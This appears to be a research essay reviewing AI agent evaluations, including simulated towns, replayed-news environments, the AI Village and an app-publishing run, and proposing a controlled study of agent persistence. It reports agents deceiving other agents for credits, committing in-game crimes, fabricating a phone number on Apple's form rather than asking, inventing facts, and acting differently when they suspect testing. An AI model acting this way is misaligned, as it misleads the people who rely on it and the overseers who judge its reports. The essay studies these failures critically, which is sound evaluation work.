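### Sleeping through the work

A simulated customer can be unrealistic in ways that help or hurt an agent. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by replaying real events. It uses news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from after 1 March 2026, later than the known training data of the models tested. The agent works through several weeks of this material on a simulated clock and can see only what was public at the time. The clock moves forward when the agent waits.

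The eight tasks include writing a daily news digest, predicting which Reddit posts will become popular, and warning of important news before a prediction market reacts. The researchers tested eight of the cheaper models, with three to six runs of each configuration and no human baseline. They also varied how the agent woke up, by letting it choose how long to sleep, write a small program to watch for events, or set alarms.

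In one run of the news digest, Claude Haiku worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. On two tasks that required a web browser, agents that chose their own sleep times sometimes skipped whole days, and alarms worked much better. GPT-4o's 12-hour pauses in the Village therefore seem less likely to be a problem specific to one old model. But alarms made agents worse at forecasting, because the agents woke too often and kept pushing their predictions towards certainty. A scaffold that prevents idleness can therefore cause other mistakes.

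Agents also stuck to poor early choices. When predicting popular Reddit posts, they typically chose early on how long to sleep between checks and barely changed it. One Qwen3.7-Plus run that checked every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, compared with 38 for runs that checked every six. The agent could see within hours which posts had become popular, so it had the feedback it needed to adjust.

Jin and colleagues found a partial remedy by starting three copies of the agent, using the output of whichever had done best so far, and shutting down weaker copies on days 2 and 7. This raised the average score in all six configurations they tried on the Reddit task, at about 1.6 times the cost. The method didn't consistently help with breaking news, where a bad early strategy wasn't the main problem. It also needs a score that arrives quickly, which an agent trying to reduce global poverty doesn't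 have.

Among the five strongest models, results on every task varied most between runs of the same model with the same way of waking up. Some of this variation came from luck on individual decisions, but a single habit, such as sleeping too long, could also affect a whole run. A researcher who ran each model once could easily mistake such a habit for a fixed trait.

### Five towns

Single-agent experiments can't show whether agents make each other more or less persistent. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four towns used one model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

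The agents had no single assigned task. They had to keep up their energy or die, and they could make laws, trade and write for one another. The rules forbade violence, theft and arson, but the software provided tools for all three. The last column of the table counts deceptions that the researchers confirmed against the town's records. In most of these, an agent begged for credits while hiding the ones it had.

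| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | Rising throughout | 5 |
| Grok | 0, all dead within four days | Rising fast until the end | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237, mostly early | 12 |

The Claude town's agents committed no crimes but had the most confirmed deceptions, so one measure isn't enough to judge agents' behavior. The deception count excludes 11 more that the agents had declared to be experiments. The Claude town also ran longer and had more survivors than the Grok town, so the counts don't show which model deceives most readily. In the mixed town, a language model flagged 28 deceptions, but the researchers could confirm only 12 when they checked the records. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of theft or arson.

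The Claude agents also cast 98% of their votes in favour. The researchers describe the town as one of stable deliberation, but this approval rate counts as rubber-stamping on their own scale. Agents in the Village similarly often accepted the first plan anyone proposed.

### How far the towns support social conclusions

The researchers ran each town several times but did not say how many, and they published figures from one representative run. They say the overall pattern was consistent. The repeated runs therefore give some support to the broad differences, such as Grok's collapse and Claude's stability, but none to the exact numbers. The ten agents in a town also influence each other constantly, so a town counts as one observation, not ten.

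Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in 0.4% when they lived in a mixed town with other models. The rate for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adopt the norms of those around them.

The evidence for Claude is very thin because the increase is only three crimes, all by one agent. The change for Grok is much larger, but the all-Grok town lasted only four days, so the comparison may cover different stages of a town's development. The researchers also attribute Grok's good behaviour to a law-abiding majority, but praise the two Claude agents for doing research amid a "high-violation majority" in the same town. In fact, two Gemini agents committed 91% of the crimes. A third Gemini agent committed only three, so neither an agent's model nor its neighbours fully explain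 its behaviour.

A more basic problem with reading these towns as societies is that an agent using a tool called "arson" in a pretend town may treat it as part of a game, and might behave differently if it could damage a real building. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are imperfect stand-ins for crime and government. They also used cheaper models, so the results may not apply to the companies' best ones.

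The GPT-5-mini agents' deaths look more like a failure to keep up a routine task than a breakdown of social order. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, and these agents never voted, so they must all have run out of energy.

### Which Village observations recur

The table compares patterns from the Village with the repeated experiments. The shops are missing from it because each ran only once.

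| Pattern in the Village | Repeated evidence | How well it supports the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Agents drift into waiting or monitoring | Shi and colleagues; Backlund and Petersson; Jin and colleagues | Well, though some models stay active |
| Agents misdiagnose a small fault and act on the mistake | Backlund and Petersson | Well for models of early 2025 |
| Agents keep a poor method despite feedback | Jin and colleagues | Fairly well, mainly on one task |
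| A false memory becomes a lasting policy | Shi and colleagues | Through individual examples |
| Teammates change how an agent behaves | Akkil and colleagues | Weakly, with one published run per town |
| Agents make false claims to get what they want | Akkil and colleagues | Confirmed cases, but no reliable rate |

Goal displacement is harder to identify. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never looked at them again, much as it wrote unused trackers during the 2025 charity drive. Yet it was the most successful model in the simulation. Unread documents are therefore weak evidence of failure on their own. A researcher would also need to know what the agent neglected while writing them, which none of these experiments measured.

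The simulations also leave out much of what makes the Village difficult. Every simulation has a fixed end, so an agent never has to decide whether an open-ended job is finished. The replayed events in ReLiveGym happen whatever the agent does, so the agent can't persuade a donor or annoy a stranger. None of the experiments gave the same task to both a single agent and a group, so they can't test Tekofsky's claim that one agent usually does about as well as the whole Village.

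## What an uncontrolled run can establish

Researchers can't rerun the week in which the Village's agents emailed real charities, the way they can restart a simulated shop. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues defend one-off experiments of this kind in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent a long, real-world task once or a few times and judge its performance mainly by reading the logs. Many of the paper's authors, including Tekofsky of AI Digest, have run such experiments, so they know the method well but also have a reason to defend it.

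### The case for open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can make AI systems look better than they are. A task precise enough for a computer to score is also precise enough for a company to train a model on, and test questions sometimes leak into training data. A model may then do well on the test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. For example, SWE-bench uses automatic tests to score software repairs, but the people who maintain the software would reject many of the repairs that pass.

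Benchmarks can also hide an ability. An agent that could book a hall may score zero because a CAPTCHA stopped it. Some tasks also cost too much to repeat. A researcher at Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. Nobody will do that hundreds of times to get an average. Kapoor and colleagues are more interested in the best an agent can do with a generous budget and some help, because an ability that is expensive and unreliable today may soon be common.

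They ask five questions to decide whether an experiment counts as an open-world evaluation:

- Does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms?
- Would the task take a person days or weeks?
- Is there only one task, or a handful?
- Can people step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test?
- Do the researchers judge the run mainly by studying its logs?

The multi-week experiments include Claude's attempt at a Pokémon game, although it took place in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world.

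Other researchers can rarely reproduce an uncontrolled run, and judging one takes time and expertise. The logs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so readers will miss things. Human help makes it hard to tell what the agent achieved by itself, and the internet changes between runs. One success under good conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

They also accept that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. The same limit applies to the Village, where Tekofsky found that Claude agents "led on nearly every goal" in 2025. Her finding is a fair description of what happened, but she warns readers to be cautious about generalising. If AI Digest had run the same goals again, other agents might have won some of them.

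### An app, ten days and five interventions

For their own first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. The researchers spent about eight hours and $50 setting it up, then did two dry runs that stopped before submitting anything to Apple.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The app works, except for its sound switch.

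People stepped in five times. The researchers attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or their own set-up. According to the essay version of the paper, they had to log in to the developer account, deal with a security prompt that Apple doesn't let software click, restart OpenClaw after a crash and approve the release. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it asked for help when it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. Somebody suggested reusing those details, but the agent found a stored key that did the same job and resumed its work. Because the researchers recorded each intervention, a reader who thinks the crash should count against the agent can change the score.

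The agent also made a mistake that doesn't appear in the count of interventions. It invented a phone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers found the number only in a later review of the logs. They had told the agent they would judge it on how often it needed unnecessary help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number instead of asking. Counting interventions is a flawed measure of autonomy because an agent that asks for a phone number gets a worse score than one that makes it up, so researchers should count false statements as well.

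The run is only modest evidence of persistence. The agent spent nearly all of the ten days waiting for Apple to review its app, and the scaffold woke it every five minutes to check. These roughly 2,900 checks accounted for about $975 of the $1,000 total cost. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the agent never had to revise a rejected app. Partway through the wait, though, it began delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files without being prompted, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

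Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for future evaluations: state which ability the run measures, document interventions, analyse and publish the logs, monitor the agent as it works, do dry runs and report the cost. AI Digest already does some of this. It has released its logs and reported running costs, and its staff vet messages to strangers. But it rarely states what a Village goal is meant to measure, and its records of interventions are scattered through the chat and the goal histories.

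### One success in one attempt

The agent published one app in one attempt. The lower end of an exact 95% interval for its true success rate, *p*, is the smallest *p* that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result this good. With one attempt, that chance is *p* itself, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. A single failure would have given an interval from 0% to 97.5%.

If all of *n* independent attempts succeed, the lower end is 0.025^(1/*n*).

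| Attempts, all successful | Lowest success rate in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |

Five successes in a row would rule out a much wider range of success rates than one does, but it would take 36 in a row to raise the lower end of the confidence interval above 90%.

These figures assume that researchers report every attempt. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

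1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and an 88% chance in twenty. Somebody who hears only about the success can't tell whether the agent is reliable or the developer ran it many times.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues see this problem in claims that AI systems can write publishable research (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). A developer can cheaply generate many papers, submit them all and announce only those that reviewers accept. The app run largely avoids the problem because the researchers disclosed both dry runs, and neither reached Apple.

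### Hundreds of hours from one memory

The hours of a Village run are not separate tests of an agent's model, because the agent begins each hour with the notes it wrote in earlier ones. This limits what can be learned from even a long run, such as the 742 hours of personal goals from July to November 2026. When Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly blamed a website, for example, it was largely acting on the same belief each time.

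A standard formula shows how much this matters. If every pair among *n* observations has correlation *ρ*, then for estimating an average they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations. With a correlation of 0.1, 742 hours are worth about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. However long the run lasts, the figure can't exceed 1/*ρ*.

The real correlations between hours are unknown, but hours far apart are probably less alike than neighbouring ones. A researcher can't tell from a single copy how much of its behaviour comes from its particular history, because that requires comparing it with copies that have different histories.

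The hours are still good evidence about the individual agent. A researcher could use them to measure how often this copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook its own errors for bugs, but would need more copies to estimate how often the model does so in general. Other agents in the same chat are only a partial substitute, since they run on different models and can pick up each other's beliefs, as they did with the list of 93 contacts.

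### Which way the biases run

Human help usually makes agents look better at recovering than they are, as the setbacks before the *Resonance* event showed. But it can also hide a recovery that was about to happen. Tekofsky writes that from July to September 2025, apart from setting goals, the staff intervened only "when agents seemed to give up or ran into insurmountable technical difficulties". Those moments test persistence best, but once the staff had stepped in, nobody could find out whether the agent would have tried something else. Viewers who asked for games and itineraries also made the agents look less persistent than they might have been if left alone.

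AI Digest's choice of which agents to keep also makes the group look better, since it retired Grok 4, which couldn't work out how to call the Village's tools, as well as o3. But replacing agents during a goal can make the group look worse, because each newcomer has to start from scratch.

The 2025 charity totals overstate how persistent the agents were, because a curious audience increased donations. Tekofsky points out that the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened, so nobody can repeat it under the same conditions.

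Difficulty using a computer mostly makes agents look worse. During the 2025 charity drive, according to AI Digest, several agents typed an email's subject into the recipient field, and o1 failed to send most of its emails. Someone who counted sent emails would conclude that o1 had hardly tried. Early in 2026, Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI gave agents some of his own work. According to a summary by Kapoor and colleagues, he found that the tasks agents could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to use a screen than when they could work in text. The Village's text-only agents avoid most of this bias, so comparisons with the other agents unfairly favour them.

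Path dependence can make a model look better or worse than it is. One bad note can make a capable model look helpless for months, and a lucky discovery on the first day can make a mediocre one look resourceful. This luck would tend to average out over many copies of a model, but it can't when there is only one.

Agents may also behave differently when they think they are being tested, and Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 the Village's agents assumed this more often. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a smaller problem for tests of ability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. That argument only partly applies to persistence, which also depends on what an agent tends to do. An agent that expects a grade may work harder and so look more persistent than it would be in ordinary use, while one that thinks its donors are simulated may make less effort.

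The internet also changes, so comparisons between years could overstate or understate progress. Later agents can find instructions and examples that earlier ones couldn't, which makes progress look faster. But social networks for AI agents gave the 2026 fundraisers a place to post where few readers had any money, which could make progress look slower.

Finally, people are more likely to write about strange weeks than ordinary ones. Suppose an agent does something bizarre in one week out of a thousand. If 15 agents run for 50 weeks and their behaviour is independent, there is a 53% chance of seeing it at least once. A reader who knows only about that episode may think it is typical.

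Successes go through the same selection. Tekofsky's review lists the benefits screener among the Village's achievements of 2025. But AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the history of that goal, reports that the agents spent their final day trying to fix a two-space indentation error and that the project ended with no real-world impact. Both accounts are defensible, since the agents built a working tool but it doesn't seem to have reduced poverty.

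Nobody has measured the size of any of these biases, so there is no good basis for assuming that they balance.

### Contradictions in the record

Anyone who tries to correct for the biases has to rely on AI Digest's records, including its machine-written goal histories. These records are unusually open but not always consistent.

Some of the contradictions are harmless, such as the different day counts for the 2025 charity drive and attendance figures for *Resonance*. Similarly, AI Digest quotes a guest who counted two pizzas, while AI Village reports three.

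Some errors in the histories of these experiments affect what a researcher would conclude. In its history of the 2026 charity drive, AI Digest writes that the agents believed in the $232 record "for weeks", but Binksmith corrected them 12 days after the drive began. According to the history of the poverty goal, the agents emailed more than 50 charities and got no replies. But Heifer International refused twice, and the agents' false story about Heifer originated in those refusals. A researcher who used only that history would miss this.

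The record of human help is a more serious problem. In a table of ten open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues describe the human role in the AI Village as "setup-only", and they use separate labels for experiments that people monitored or collaborated on. They also credit the Village with "sustained multi-week execution".

The staff did far more than set up the experiment. Besides telling the agents to stop looking for a venue, Binksmith told o4-mini on its first day that it was making things up. A few days later, according to AI Digest, he had to step in after Gemini 2.5 Pro announced more than 40 times in a row that it would stop using its computer. Tekofsky co-wrote the paper and has described many interventions herself, so the label is probably an oversimplification rather than the result of missing information. It may also describe how AI Digest would like the Village to work.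 But a reader who sees only the table will credit the agents with decisions that people made.

AI Digest's own pages can give the same impression. According to a standard note on the page for the 2026 charity drive, the agents have been working "almost entirely autonomously" since the opening message. The text below the note describes how staff corrected the target, fixed a bug and urged the agents to be more creative. The note may well be true of most hours of the run. But a few minutes of advice can determine what an agent does for the next week, so the proportion of hours without help is a poor measure of independence.

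### Failures nobody thought to test

The Village is still useful because watching agents in the real world can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to test for. A benchmark designer is unlikely to write a test for whether an agent will report the hashes of files that don't exist. Automatic scoring would have counted the iPhone app as a success and missed the invented phone number.

One well-documented case can also suggest what to test next. For example, after o3 made up many things, AI Digest tested the model with an empty memory. Tekofsky compares the Village to anthropology, and anthropologists also learn things by living somewhere that they wouldn't have known to ask about in a questionnaire.

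Such cases still can't show how common a behaviour is, and somebody has to notice them in an enormous log. Kirgis and colleagues admit that when reading their own logs, they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations.

### A partly controlled example

Kirgis and colleagues have dealt with some of these problems. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then rejected both of the agents' submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

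Before the runs, the median estimate among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Collecting predictions beforehand makes it harder for researchers to decide later that they had expected the result.

The two agents handled the engineering but rarely reconsidered their plans. One scheduled 42 hours for exploring different ideas and settled on one after five hours. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of the run on a paper arguing that no solution existed. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised both agents' papers, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both kept their goal for six days, but neither changed its method as much as strategic persistence required.

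The researchers logged three interventions: a fix for a software fault, a 24-hour extension and a request for clearer writing. The fault is a reason for caution, because it made one agent lose its working context 14 times and the other five times, but both agents failed in similar ways.

The researchers repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent made many of the same mistakes, but it spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, while the first two agents had left more than half of their money unspent. The repeat shows that the failures weren't limited to one combination of model and scaffold. But it changed both at once, so it can't show how much either contributed. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* made the broader point that the study tested the scaffold as well as the model.

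Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclosed this and plan to invite "adversarial collaborators" onto the core team of later studies. AI Digest could do the same, since its staff also have views about how fast AI is progressing.

### A stronger design

To test whether one model recovers from setbacks more often than another, researchers could start 20 copies of each from the same saved memory and run every copy separately in the same scaffold. They would randomly assign the copies to accounts and starting times so that neither model got better conditions.

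AI Digest's dataset contains old memory files, so researchers could give one set of copies Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes from July 2025 and start a second set with empty memories. If the copies with notes blamed websites for their own misclicks much more often than the copies without them, the notes would be largely responsible. That would answer Tekofsky's question about whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same habit.

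The study would also need two baselines. One is a single agent with as much computing power as a whole group, which would test AI Digest's informal finding that one agent does about as well as the Village. Each group would count as one observation, like each simulated town, so this comparison needs many groups. The other baseline is people with the same tools, hours and information as the agents. Without this human baseline, it is hard to know whether 26 days without a venue is unusually bad.

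Every copy of the agent should face the same planned setback, such as losing access to an account on the third day. Staff could remove irrelevant obstacles like CAPTCHAs, but they would log each intervention with its time, reason and exact wording. They could also measure the effect of advice by using a computer to randomize whether an agent gets a hint whenever it has been stuck for two hours.

Before the first run, the researchers should publish the outcomes they plan to measure. Useful ones would be the share of copies that return to the goal without help within ten run hours, how long each copy takes to try a different method, and how many false reports it makes. Afterwards, they should release the logs and costs of every run, including failed ones.

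Twenty copies of each model would be enough to detect a large difference. If 14 copies of one model recovered and only six of the other did, the chance of a gap at least that large between equally good models would be about 2.6%. With ten copies of each, the chance for the same proportions (seven and three) would be 18%, which is too high to be convincing.

This needn't be very expensive. In June 2026, running one agent in the Village cost roughly $8 an hour. At that rate, forty copies working for 40 hours each would cost about $13,000, not counting staff or the human baseline. Prices vary between models, but this is not much more than AI Digest was spending each month.

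Running copies of an agent in parallel won't suit every goal. Forty agents raising money at once would write to many of the same people, and each appeal would make the next less welcome. Parallel runs are easier for goals that don't depend on a shared audience, such as setting up an online shop or answering a research question. An event in a park that relies on curious strangers would still have to be tested in a single run.
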